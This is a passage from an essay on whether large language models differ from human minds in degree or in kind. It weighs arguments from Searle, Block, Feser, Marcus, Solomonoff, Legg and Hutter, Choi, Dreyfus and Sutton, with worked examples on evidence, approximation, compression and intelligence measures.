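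The same arithmetic shows that performance can count as evidence, although Maudlin answered "No, of course not" when another commenter asked whether performance alone could ever be good enough to count. The machine's pass doubled the odds, and a better exam would raise them further. If the questions were so unlike the training text that a machine without the ability had only a 4 percent chance of passing, the ratio would be 20 and the probability 95 percent. Passing more exams would also help, but only as far as they were independent. Six passes with a ratio of 2 each would give odds of 64 to 1 if the exams were independent, and much lower odds if the same memorised text had helped with all six. Behaviour provides no evidence only when the ratio is exactly 1, as it is for Block's table, which would pass every conversational test whether or not it could think.

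People disagree mainly about the 40 percent figure. Many critics would put it high because they believe that LLMs only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have already seen. A commenter at Leiter Reports who has written a book on these issues thought this claim unhelpful. When inputs vary in very many ways, almost every new input falls outside the range of the training examples, so nearly everything a network does with new inputs counts as extrapolation.

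### The Chinese room and the stage magician

The philosopher John Searle went further than Maudlin and argued in 1980 that no program could give a computer understanding, however well the computer behaved. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which symbols to send out in response to others. The rules identify the symbols purely by shape. The people outside regard one batch as questions and the symbols he sends out as answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the rules as a program would not understand Chinese either, because it would do only what he did.

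Block's table follows one very simple process, whereas Searle's rules could be any program, including one that learns and reasons. Searle's conclusion therefore covers every possible computer program, so it needs a stronger argument than Block's.

The usual answer, known as the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, with its rules and records, may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle replied that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still not understand a word. But that may show only that his head could contain a second system whose understanding he did not share. The essay *Verbal parity* adds that the room as described may lack the right structure. It argues that the room would understand Chinese if it composed its answers by consulting an internal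 model of how things in the world relate to one another.

Most of the argument's force comes from how absurd it seems that a room could understand anything. Block reports a thought experiment by the philosopher William Lycan that gives a reason to distrust such reactions. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and you might find it just as absurd that they had anything to do with a mind. Block had his own doubts about behaviour as evidence of intelligence, but he did not accept Searle's general conclusion. He held that some systems that work by manipulating symbols are intelligent, and that whether a system is intelligent depends on how its inner states cause one another.

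In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) applies Searle's distinction to Chen and colleagues. He first objects that their definition fits a good imitation as well as the real thing, so meeting it doesn't prove that a machine is intelligent, just as defining gold as a yellow metal wouldn't prove that a miner had found gold. Feser takes the essence of intelligence to be forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He argues that skill at mathematics or language normally follows from intelligence but is distinct from it.

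Feser also rejects the idea that intelligence and mimicry are rival hypotheses to be weighed against the evidence. We know that the stage magicians Penn and Teller are faking because they use sleight of hand, which can only imitate magic, however astonishing the result. We don't infer it from fakery being the best explanation of the show. Feser argues that an algorithm likewise can only imitate intelligence, because it responds to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. The letters "love" usually go with the concept of love, so the output can look as though the machine grasped the concept, and more data would only make the simulation more convincing.

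If this is right, Chen and colleagues' list of achievements is irrelevant, because we can already rule out intelligence from a theory of how the machine works. But Feser assumes what he needs to prove when he draws the comparison with magicians. We can dismiss sleight of hand because everyone agrees that it is not magic, but not everyone agrees that responding to physical form excludes grasping meaning. Brain cells also respond to physical signals, and a reader of Feser's blog asked how people learn what words mean when they have only sounds, sights and other people's behaviour to go on. Another reader asked for a specific thing that a computer could never do if Feser was right. Without one, the claim that AI only mimics intelligence doesn't change what we should expect a machine to do.

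### Pigeons and news websites

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus rely on experiments instead. They answered Chen and colleagues in Nature's correspondence pages in 2026, and Marcus published a longer version of their letter as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which argues that Chen and colleagues confuse success on tests with the flexibility that "general intelligence" originally meant. Developers often train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material, so models that score well may do worse outside the test. In one set of medical studies they cite, models still gave correct answers after researchers removed information the models should have needed, but became unreliable when the questions changed slightly.

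Their general point is that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland published an experiment in which they trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from photographs without. The birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. A person could do this using the concept of a human being, but it would be rash to assume that the pigeons can do everything else people can do with that concept. We should be wary of inferring a general ability from success at a narrow task, even when the success extends to new cases. Behaviour could still reveal the difference here, because a few tasks of another sort would quickly show what the pigeons cannot do.

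The letter's main evidence about LLMs is an experiment that Quattrociocchi helped to run. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six LLMs the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, an organisation whose experts had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated about a third of those unreliable.

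The researchers then withheld the homepages and gave the models only the web addresses. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for perfect answers. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's only from 0.79 to 0.77. Models that seemed to be assessing a page could therefore do nearly as well without seeing it, perhaps because they had learned the outlet's reputation in training.

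In another part of the study, which covered 27 Italian sites, 50 Italian speakers with no training in judging sources followed the same steps as Gemini 2.0 Flash. They chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. People and Gemini both ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini usually ranked openness about ownership in its top three, while people often ranked it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

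The main text of the study does not support the description given by Marcus and his co-authors. They say that LLMs often matched people's verdicts but reached them differently, and that people held back when the evidence was thin while the LLMs stayed confident. The models largely matched the experts, but the untrained participants' verdicts bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, and Gemini rejected 77 percent of the sites those participants had called reliable. Participants had to answer yes or no, and the main text reports no measure of anyone's confidence.

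Gemini ranked the criteria differently from the volunteers, but this does not count against it either. Professional fact-checkers also want to know who owns a site, so Gemini's ranking was closer to theirs in that respect. The result with the web addresses is much better evidence that a correct answer can come from something other than the judgement it seems to show, though a well-read person could also recognise many outlets by name. The researchers found this result by changing the models' input and comparing the answers, without looking inside the models. The study supports the warning about easy tests, but it also shows how more careful tests of behaviour can expose a shortcut.

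### Why an unfinished general intelligence might look unimpressive

Behaviour might also make a machine look further from human level than it is. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) note that researchers can think of reasonable tests for a finished human-level machine, such as taking a university degree on the same terms as other students, but cannot agree on a test that would show a machine to be halfway there. One suggestion was to send a robot into an unfamiliar house to make coffee. For every such test, some researchers think only a machine well on the way to general intelligence could pass, while others expect that a system built for that one job could.

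Goertzel and Wigmore, who were working on an AGI project called OpenCog, suggest that the difficulty may lie in intelligence itself. Suppose human-level intelligence needs ten components that depend on one another, such as several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. A machine with all ten would be human-level, one with eight would be severely impaired, and one with six or seven could hardly do anything. They call this cognitive synergy. The numbers are only an illustration, and no theory of AGI specifies ten such parts.

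Synergy would explain why a nearly complete machine might score badly. To explain why no test can track progress, they also assume that for any given task, some much simpler system built only for that task will beat the incomplete general one. This might be true because a component that has to work with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. Someone comparing scores would then pick the wrong machine, because high scores would usually come from narrow systems, while a machine two parts short of human level could score low.

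The Chicago physicists also had to judge an unfinished machine, but they could tell from *k* how far they still had to go. If Goertzel and Wigmore are right, researchers cannot tell from test scores how far a machine is from intelligence, and would need a theory of what the missing components are.

They say they have proved nothing. Their hypothesis is also convenient for anyone whose project has produced few impressive results, since it implies that developers need not worry much about producing them along the way, though they deny proposing it for that reason. LLMs improved at many tasks at once over several years, without the long period of near-uselessness that the ten-part example would suggest. Synergy could still matter for something LLMs lack. For example, GPT-5's failure to store new long-term memories might limit its other abilities much more than the weight of memory storage in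 Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring suggests. In any case, the argument concerns unfinished machines, so it gives no reason to doubt a finished one that passes the university test.

### Would the same standard rule out other people?

Chen and colleagues point out that we judge other people without looking inside their heads. This is also a strong reply to Block, Maudlin and Searle. If behaviour is never enough, then none of us knows that anyone else can think, which is absurd.

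Maudlin answers that we never judge people by behaviour alone. Each of us knows what it is to work something out, and we have good reason to believe that other people, who have the same kind of brain, do it in a similar way. We have no such background knowledge about a computer, so we can consistently accept a conversation as proof enough of a person's intelligence and ask for more from a machine. The weakness of this answer is that each of us is generalising to billions of people from a single case, our own. Still, it shows that we can accept Maudlin's standard without giving up our knowledge of other minds.

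In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) writes that we do not fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but we do know that LLMs work by statistically optimised prediction of the next piece of text. He holds that this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, so the explanation does not need to include intelligence. On his view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

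No machine could meet that condition, because everything a working machine does follows from its mechanism. Humans might fail it too. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of brain cells, people would conclude that they had learned how human intelligence works, not that humans had never been intelligent. Similarly, knowing that a network predicts text does not settle whether its procedure deserves to be called reasoning.

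The reply from other minds does succeed against anyone who would deny intelligence to a machine merely because it works differently from us. Block makes this point with a story in which humans meet Martians, learn their languages, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists on both planets then discover that Martian minds work by quite different mechanisms. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide then that the Martians had never been intelligent. Block counts only certain processes as unintelligent, such as looking up replies that someone else wrote. A critic who accepts this has to identify a process that could produce the machine's successes without intelligence, and showing that the machine is unlike a brain is not enough. For LLMs the obvious candidate is reuse of what people have already written, since LLMs learned from an enormous store of human text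 that the Martians never had. How much of their success this reuse explains depends on how well they handle problems that the text does not cover and on what their networks compute internally.

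## The case from theory that the gap is one of degree

Block and Maudlin would want to know how a machine produces its answers before crediting it with intelligence. Some theorists think we already know enough about neural networks to conclude that they differ from minds only in degree. They argue that brains compute, as transistor machines do, and that a large enough network can represent practically any function, including whatever a brain computes. They also hold that a network that learns to predict well has to find the patterns behind what it predicts, and that intelligence is the ability to use such patterns to succeed in many environments. If all this is right, a network that predicts better is more intelligent, and developers could reach human level by improving what networks already do.

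### Brains and transistor machines both compute

To a first approximation, a brain cell either fires or does not. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) uses this all-or-none behaviour to describe networks of brain cells in logic. Suppose a model cell fires when the number of its active inputs reaches a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of 2, it fires only if both inputs are active, so it works as an AND gate. With a threshold of 1, it works as an OR gate, and an input that blocks firing can be used to make a NOT gate. Engineers build the same gates from transistors. McCulloch and Pitts found that logic can describe the behaviour of every such network, and that any logical expression meeting certain conditions describes the behaviour of some network.

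In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He showed that one such machine is universal, meaning that it can do whatever any other would do if given a description of that machine on its tape. With enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can likewise simulate any other, so the material it is made of, whether transistors or gears, does not limit what it can calculate. *The Computational Theory of Cognition* credits McCulloch and Pitts, rather than Turing, with first using Turing's machines as a model of thinking.

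Turing applied this to brains in a letter of about June 1951 to the computing pioneer Beatrice Worsley, who was studying his machines. He doubted that she would find an essential difference between brains and computers in how neurons behave. He argued that if a neuron could be described as a random process, a large and fast enough computer could calculate samples of what a brain made of such neurons would do. He expected any attempt to draw a sharp line between the abilities of machines and brains to fail, and thought the difference "largely a quantitative matter". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints an extract from the letter, held in the Smithsonian Institution's archives.

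Turing had two reservations. A machine would probably need immensely more storage than any had in 1951, perhaps more than any ever would, and even with enough storage people might never find the right program. Storage now looks like much less of an obstacle. In 1950 he had guessed that a machine would need about 10⁹ binary digits to do well in the imitation game, and a network with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16,000 times as much. But the reservation about the program isn't about quantity, because a bigger machine would still need the right program.

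Some critics doubt that Turing's idea of computation fits the brain. Brooks, in *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*, worries that it may be too limited for biology because it deals with functions of whole numbers. Aschieri, in *The Brain-as-Digital-Computer Fallacy*, objects that Turing was formalising what a mathematician does with pencil and paper and did not offer a theory of physical processes.

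*Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (2022) recounts how Turing considered a similar objection. He treated the nervous system as a continuous machine, one whose quantities vary smoothly, and discussed a simpler example, the differential analyser, which solved equations mechanically. A digital computer could not reproduce such a machine's output exactly, but it could choose at random among nearby values with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the difference. Brain cells are also noisy, so a simulation whose rounding errors are smaller than the noise should lose nothing that a brain could depend on.

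This reply assumes that a computer can calculate everything in the physics of the brain. *Will AI Succeed?* argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of thinking uncomputable, and that no such argument is generally accepted. A computer might therefore be able to do everything a brain does, but the lack of an accepted argument against this does not prove it.

Agüera y Arcas goes further than Turing did in the letter. In Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he says that brains are literally computers. Whether he is right depends on what one calls a computer, but the argument doesn't require calling brains computers. *The Resilience of Computationalism* points out that someone who holds that brains compute need only accept a partial analogy between a brain and an ordinary computer.

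Even if a computer could do everything a brain does, present networks might still differ from minds in kind. A laptop can run both a spreadsheet and a chess program, but adding rows to the spreadsheet will never turn it into a chess program.

### What a large enough network can represent

Turing also proposed a way to find the right program. In 1948 he described networks of simple neuron-like elements, wired largely at random, that a teacher would shape through "appropriate interference, mimicking education". According to Copeland and Proudfoot's *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, such a network could learn any task that a Turing machine can carry out, given enough elements.

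The universal approximation theorem is a related result about modern networks. Take one layer of *m* artificial neurons, multiply the output of each by a further weight *c*, and add the results:

*F*(*x*) = *c*₁*f*(*w*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + *c*₂*f*(*w*₂·*x* + *b*₂) + … + *c*ₘ*f*(*w*ₘ·*x* + *b*ₘ)

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *w*₁·*x* is the first neuron's weighted sum of them, and *f* is the simple function that every neuron applies to its sum. Suppose *f* is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, and is not a polynomial. Then for any continuous function *g* on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any error ε above zero, some number of neurons and some set of weights make *F*(*x*) differ from *g*(*x*) by less than ε everywhere in the range. George Cybenko proved an early version of this result in 1989.

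A simple case shows why. With one input and the common choice of *f* that turns negative numbers into zero, three neurons can make a tent:

*f*(*x*) − 2*f*(*x* − 1) + *f*(*x* − 2)

This tent-shaped function is zero until *x* = 0, rises to 1 at *x* = 1, falls back to zero at *x* = 2 and stays there. Adding narrow tents of different heights side by side produces a chain of short straight lines that can approximate any continuous curve. Ten tents can approximate *x*² between 0 and 1 to within 1/400.

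The tents also show how little the theorem implies about intelligence. Each tent stores the right answer at one point and the network fills in between, so it is close to a lookup table. It fails outside the range, where the ten tents give 0 rather than 4 at *x* = 2. The network also becomes impossibly large as inputs are added, because a grid with ten points along each of 100 inputs has 10¹⁰⁰ points. More efficient designs need far fewer neurons for many functions, but the theorem sets no upper limit on *m*. It also implies only that the weights exist, not that training would find them.

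In another letter that Gonçalves prints, Turing told Worsley that one finite machine can always imitate another in theory, but that the easy method might require an exponentially larger imitator. He thought a better method could probably avoid this.

Like networks, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. Karl Weierstrass proved this for polynomials in 1885, but the result is not usually taken to show that a polynomial differs from a mind only in degree.

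Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, claim more strongly that the networks behind LLMs are "provably capable of any computation". For the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, this holds only if the model can write out as many intermediate steps as it needs, because it does a limited amount of computation before each word.

Agüera y Arcas told MIT's Poggio Lab that he had expected some arrangement of artificial neurons to do what brains do, because a theorem shows that networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. But in 2015, when his team was building a next-word predictor for phone keyboards, neither he nor anyone he knew expected that kind of training to produce general intelligence. The theorem gave him reason to think that suitable weights existed, but not that training a network to predict words would find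 them.

### Why good prediction might require understanding

The case also needs a reason to think that training moves a network towards intelligence. Information theory, which the American engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers one by linking prediction to compression.

Recording which of eight equally likely events has happened takes 3 bits, or binary digits, because three bits give eight labels, from 000 to 111. In general, the ideal code uses log₂(1/*p*) bits for an event of probability *p*, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits for a probability of 1/8 and 1 bit for a probability of 1/2.

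A program can use a language model to compress text by storing more probable words in fewer bits. If the model gives the next word a probability of 1/8, the program needs 3 bits to store it, and if a better model gives it 1/2, the program needs only 1. The recipient runs the same model to turn the bits back into words. If these were the averages over a thousand words, the better model would cut the file from 3,000 bits to 1,000. The average number of bits needed for each piece of unseen text is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, which companies such as OpenAI track as their models grow. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text, if the size of the model itself is not counted.

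In an interview with Crockett (*Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025), Agüera y Arcas says that making a compact representation of something "forces understanding". In his example, a learner can memorise the one-digit times table, but there are too many products of three-digit numbers to memorise, so the learner has to work out a method. He accepts Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed image with some detail lost, but denies that this makes it unintelligent.

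The multiplication example works for a person but not for a large LLM, which has room to store every product of two three-digit numbers. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 of them, and at 20 bits each they fill about 2 megabytes, while a trillion 16-bit weights fill 2 million megabytes. The model couldn't store the products of much longer numbers, since two ten-digit numbers have about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible products, but getting those right would barely improve its predictions. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is the answer to a hard sum, and that guessing adds 10 bits to the model's loss on each such answer. Learning arithmetic perfectly would then lower its average loss by 10/10,000 = 0.001 bits per word. So a model might predict text very well without learning arithmetic, although perfect prediction would require it.

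In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a hypothetical perfect predictor. It considers every program that might be generating the data. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the predictor discards every program whose output does not match them. To find the probability of a particular continuation, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that produce that continuation and divides by the total weight of all remaining programs.

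Suppose that the data so far are 01010101 and that only two programs fit. One, 10 bits long, prints 01 forever. The other, 15 bits long, prints 01010101 and then only 1s. (The lengths are invented.) The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the predictor gives a probability of 32/33, or about 97 percent, that the next digit is 0. Solomonoff's method is thus an exact form of the old advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The length of the shortest program that produces a given output is the output's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*.

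The method would work very well if anyone could carry it out. Solomonoff proved a limit on its errors for binary data from any process that a program can describe, including a random one. If the shortest description of the process takes *K* bits, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities have an expected total of at most about 0.35 × *K*, even over an endless sequence, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The limit holds without any advance information about whether the data come from weather, grammar or chess.

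### Intelligence as success across environments

Solomonoff's predictor only watches, whereas an intelligent creature also has to act. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that includes action:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*), added up over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
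- *μ* is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a program could simulate and in which the total reward lies between 0 and 1.
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
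- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.
- Σ means that the weighted rewards are added together, and *Υ* (upsilon) is the resulting score.

Imagine that there are only two environments, a simple one that takes 2 bits to describe and a complex one that takes 5:

| | Simple environment | Complex environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2⁻² = 1/4 | 2⁻⁵ = 1/32 | |
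| Specialist's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.225 + 0.003 = 0.228 |
| All-rounder's expected reward | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.150 + 0.031 = 0.181 |

The specialist gets the higher score, although the all-rounder has the higher average reward (0.8 against 0.5) and does ten times better in the complex environment. The effect is far stronger for the environments people care about. If simulating a law firm took only 1,000 bits, its weight would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, and success there would barely change the score.

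The score also depends on the programming language used to measure the lengths. In a language that described the complex environment in 2 bits and the simple one in 5, the all-rounder would win by 0.269 to 0.053. Changing the language changes each *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large enough to reverse a ranking.

The formula scores a chess program, an LLM and a person on the same scale, but a common scale cannot show that the differences between them are differences of degree, though it may give that impression. An apple and a hammer both have a weight in grams, but a larger amount of apple still cannot drive a nail. The gap is one of degree only if more of what a network already has would close it, and the formula does not cover how an agent could raise its score.

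### Agüera y Arcas on prediction and brains

*What is Intelligence?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2025) is a current statement of the view that combines several of these ideas. Its central proposal is that prediction and intelligence are equivalent. The book takes a functionalist approach, in which what matters about a thing is what it does. For example, an artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes would be a kidney if it did the work of one. The book likewise treats intelligence as a matter of what a system does, whatever it is made of.

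Agüera y Arcas came to this view partly through LaMDA, a language model Google had developed by 2021. He told Poggio Lab that LaMDA could write a short working function that was not in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a term he had just defined. He thought that getting from there to general intelligence would take only more scale and some tweaking, not a "profound qualitative jump".

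Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, find support for this in the brain. They describe the human cortex as an array of repeated columns of cells that evolution enlarged mainly by adding more columns. One area of the cortex specialises in reading, a skill far too recent to have evolved, so the cortex must be able to learn tasks that evolution never prepared it for. If adding more of the same tissue made our ancestors cleverer, enlarging a network might make a machine cleverer too. But the brains that evolution enlarged already belonged to animals that could see, remember and find their way about, so their growth is poor evidence about what happens when engineers enlarge a network with a different design and history.

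Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, also see no qualitative difference between human intelligence and that of many animals, except that only humans have complex language. They do not simply extend this view to chatbots, which they say lack a body and apparently lack awareness. Humans and other animals could therefore differ in degree while machines differ from both in kind.

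Agüera y Arcas also told Crockett that the success of LLMs was "a very powerful vindication" of the hypothesis that brains evolved to predict. That inference rests on the judgement that LLMs behave intelligently, so it would be circular to then use the hypothesis as separate evidence that LLMs are intelligent. The hypothesis does not depend on LLMs alone, because it has a much longer history in neuroscience, but evidence that brains predict does not support the further claim that they do nothing else.

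Agüera y Arcas also does not believe that growth will close every gap. He told Poggio Lab that a few years ago some researchers hoped a longer context window, the text a model can consider at once, would become long-term memory. Models can now take in roughly the whole of *The Lord of the Rings*, which no person could hold in mind, but they still lack long-term memory. If he is right, memory is a difference in kind only in the modest sense that developers have to add something new, which he expects they can do. His position is better described as the claim that no barrier separates networks from minds than as the claim that networks lack only size.

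Block's table of conversations is a problem for the functionalist part of the book. Agüera y Arcas counts two functions as equivalent if they always give the same outputs for the same inputs. By that standard, a table that gave all of a person's replies would be equivalent to the person. Anyone who wants to put machines and minds on one scale but thinks the table has no intelligence needs a measure that depends on how a system produces its outputs.

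### Choi's intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes such a measure, the intelligence density of a system *S*:

*I*(*S*) = log₂ *N*(*S*) / *C*(*S*)

*C*(*S*) is the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its program and stored data. For a neural network, it is the total size of the weights. *N*(*S*) is the number of independent outputs, meaning outputs that barely help predict one another. The density is therefore high if a short description produces many independent outputs.

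Applying the formula to a logic gate and to three ways of multiplying gives these approximate results:

| System | *C*, in bits | log₂ *N* | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gate | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Stored table, 10 × 10 products | 700 | 6.6 | 0.009 |
| Stored table, 100 × 100 products | 140,000 | 13.3 | 0.0001 |
| Method for multiplying *n*-digit numbers | 800 | 6.6*n* | 0.008*n* |

The logic gate scores higher than either table, and higher than the multiplication method on short numbers, so a single measurement of density is not a good guide to intelligence. Choi therefore looks at how density changes as the task grows. A table needs a new entry for every new product, so its density falls towards zero. The multiplication method stays at 800 bits however long the numbers get, so its density rises without limit and is about 8 for thousand-digit numbers. Choi says the table memorises multiplication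 and the method knows it. Circuits that add numbers of a fixed length fall in between. They need more gates for longer numbers, so their density stays level, and Choi says they compute addition without knowing it.

Choi puts logic gates, LLMs and brains on one continuous scale, but finds a difference in kind between memorising and knowing. Choi writes that this difference is "not a matter of degree but of asymptotic structure", meaning that it depends on what happens as the task grows without limit. Enlarging a table does not turn memorising into knowing. Choi classes both LLMs and brains as systems that know, so on this account the gap between them can be one of degree, while both differ in kind from Block's table.

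The classification is easier to meet than it sounds. A tiny program that repeats whatever anyone types has a fixed size and an unlimited number of independent outputs, so its density rises without limit. Choi could reasonably answer that the program can only copy, which is trivial, but then rising density is a sign of intelligence only if the task is worth knowing. Density also does not depend on whether outputs are correct. Choi describes a system that generalises without limit but gets things wrong as "poorly calibrated" rather than unintelligent.

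Choi's verdict on LLMs needs more support. An LLM's weights stay the same size as it writes more text, which satisfies half of the definition. The other half requires it to keep producing independent outputs as the task grows, and those outputs must also be correct if it is to know multiplication in the ordinary sense. A model might have a general method for multiplying, or it might have stored many short products and guess at long ones. To find out which, Choi proposes setting a problem too long for the system to have memorised and checking whether each step follows from the one before by the same short rule. This is a sensible test, but Choi's theory only identifies the evidence that would count, and someone still has to observe what the machine does.

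### Ideals that nobody can calculate

Solomonoff's predictor and Legg and Hutter's score both depend on Kolmogorov complexity (*K*), and no program can calculate *K* for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With perhaps a thousand extra bits, a programmer could make it search through all strings, find the first with a *K* above a million bits, and print it. A program of about 11,000 bits would then have printed a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Choi partly avoids this problem, because someone who knows that a system applies one short rule to ever larger inputs can work out how its density grows without exact values of *K*.

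An ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. Agüera y Arcas compares present AI to steam engines before physicists understood heat. Those engines got such an ideal in 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that no heat engine can exceed a certain efficiency, which depends only on its hottest and coldest temperatures. Engineers can calculate that limit and measure how far a real engine falls short of it. Researchers can find an upper estimate of *K* by looking for ever shorter programs, but in general they can never be sure that they have found the shortest, so they cannot measure how far a network is from Solomonoff's ideal in the same way.

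The more serious objection is that these theories do not show that training brings a network close to the ideal. Solomonoff's predictor weighs every possible program, whereas training adjusts a single network in small steps, mostly on human text. Legg and Hutter's score covers every environment that a program could simulate, but low loss on human text is evidence about only a small part of that range. Two models could reach the same loss in different ways, one by learning some general methods and the other by memorising more phrases, and the first might be much nearer to human level.

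Defenders of the view can answer that a network cannot store everything it reads, so training should favour general methods, which take up less room. This is a good reason to expect some general methods, and it fits how LaMDA handled terms it had just encountered. But it does not show which methods a network will learn. A larger network also has more room for memorised answers, and a method that is very important for reaching human-level intelligence may barely lower the loss, as with long multiplication.

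## The case that present machines lack a capacity that minds have

Several well-known AI researchers think present systems lack a capacity that people have, and that improving the systems at what they already do won't bring them to human level unless someone adds it. A network can keep getting better at predicting text without ever learning long multiplication, and these researchers think it can also fail to learn this far more important capacity. They disagree about which capacity is missing, but none of them thinks a machine could never have it.

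### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In 1972 the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave this view its best-known image. Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal, and Dreyfus answered that, by that definition, anyone who climbed a tree could claim progress towards the moon. Every branch brings the climber closer, but the tree has a top, and going further requires coming down and building a rocket. Dreyfus later used the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that, because the first step succeeded, more steps of the same sort will reach the goal.

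He had plenty of examples from early AI. In 1957 a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic work on logic, and Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Ten years later the best chess programs still played at an amateur level. US agencies had also spent about $20 million on machine translation, and in 1966 an official committee saw no prospect of useful results soon.

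A run of failed predictions doesn't show that the next one will fail. But Dreyfus pointed out in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had also given reasons to expect the failures where they occurred. For chess, his reason was that a strong player sees at once which part of the board matters and then considers perhaps 100 moves, while one program worked through 26,000 before choosing one.

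Chess turned out to be a bad example for this argument, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 largely by searching far more positions, up to 200 million a second. Translation is a better example, because it became good only after engineers gave up hand-written rules and trained neural networks. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* traces this split between programming symbols and imitating the brain back to the early 1950s. Hubert Dreyfus aimed his original argument at programmed symbols, so it doesn't automatically apply to networks. A critic who thinks that LLMs can't be scaled up to human-level intelligence has to show that such intelligence needs a capacity that LLMs lack and that enlarging them would not produce.

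### Learning after training ends

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta thinks LLMs lack the ability to learn. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. An LLM's weights stay fixed after training, so nothing its users say changes them. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Sutton says that a model will predict your answer but does not adjust when you answer something else. He also argues that an LLM has no goal, because a system trained to copy what people write has nothing like reward to establish whether an action was right.

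Sutton thinks minds must keep learning because the world is far more complex than any mind in it. The world contains many other agents, each equally complex, so no agent can model the whole world accurately. An agent has to rely on rough approximations that fit its own surroundings, and revise them when those surroundings change. More training in advance can't remove this need, because no text records what the person across the table is thinking today.

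Patel objected that models do adjust within a conversation. Halfway through a maths problem, a model may write that its approach was wrong and start again. Developers now also train LLMs with reinforcement learning, so a model that wins gold at a mathematics olympiad seems to have at least the goal of solving the problem. Sutton answered that a mathematician can compute the consequences of a step, but an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions.

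Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, adds that a deployed system keeps information in the text in front of it and in any outside files or databases it can search, as well as in its weights. A system that writes down what went wrong today and reads the note tomorrow has learned something, even though its weights haven't changed. Lin accepts that LLMs don't keep learning in use, but warns that this doesn't settle what such systems could become. However, nobody learns to play the violin by rereading notes on yesterday's practice, and Sutton wants machines that form new concepts while in use, as networks do in training.

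Henry Molaison, an American, lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He was still intelligent, scoring 112 on an IQ test two years later (the average is 100), but he couldn't have learned a new profession. Even he could slowly learn some manual skills, so his brain was less fixed than an LLM's weights. His case suggests that a machine that never learns could reason as well as a person and still fail at many human jobs.

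Developers could simply keep training a model while people use it, but this tends to damage what it already knows. In the simplest form of training, each weight *w*ᵢ changes by

−*α* × *g*ᵢ

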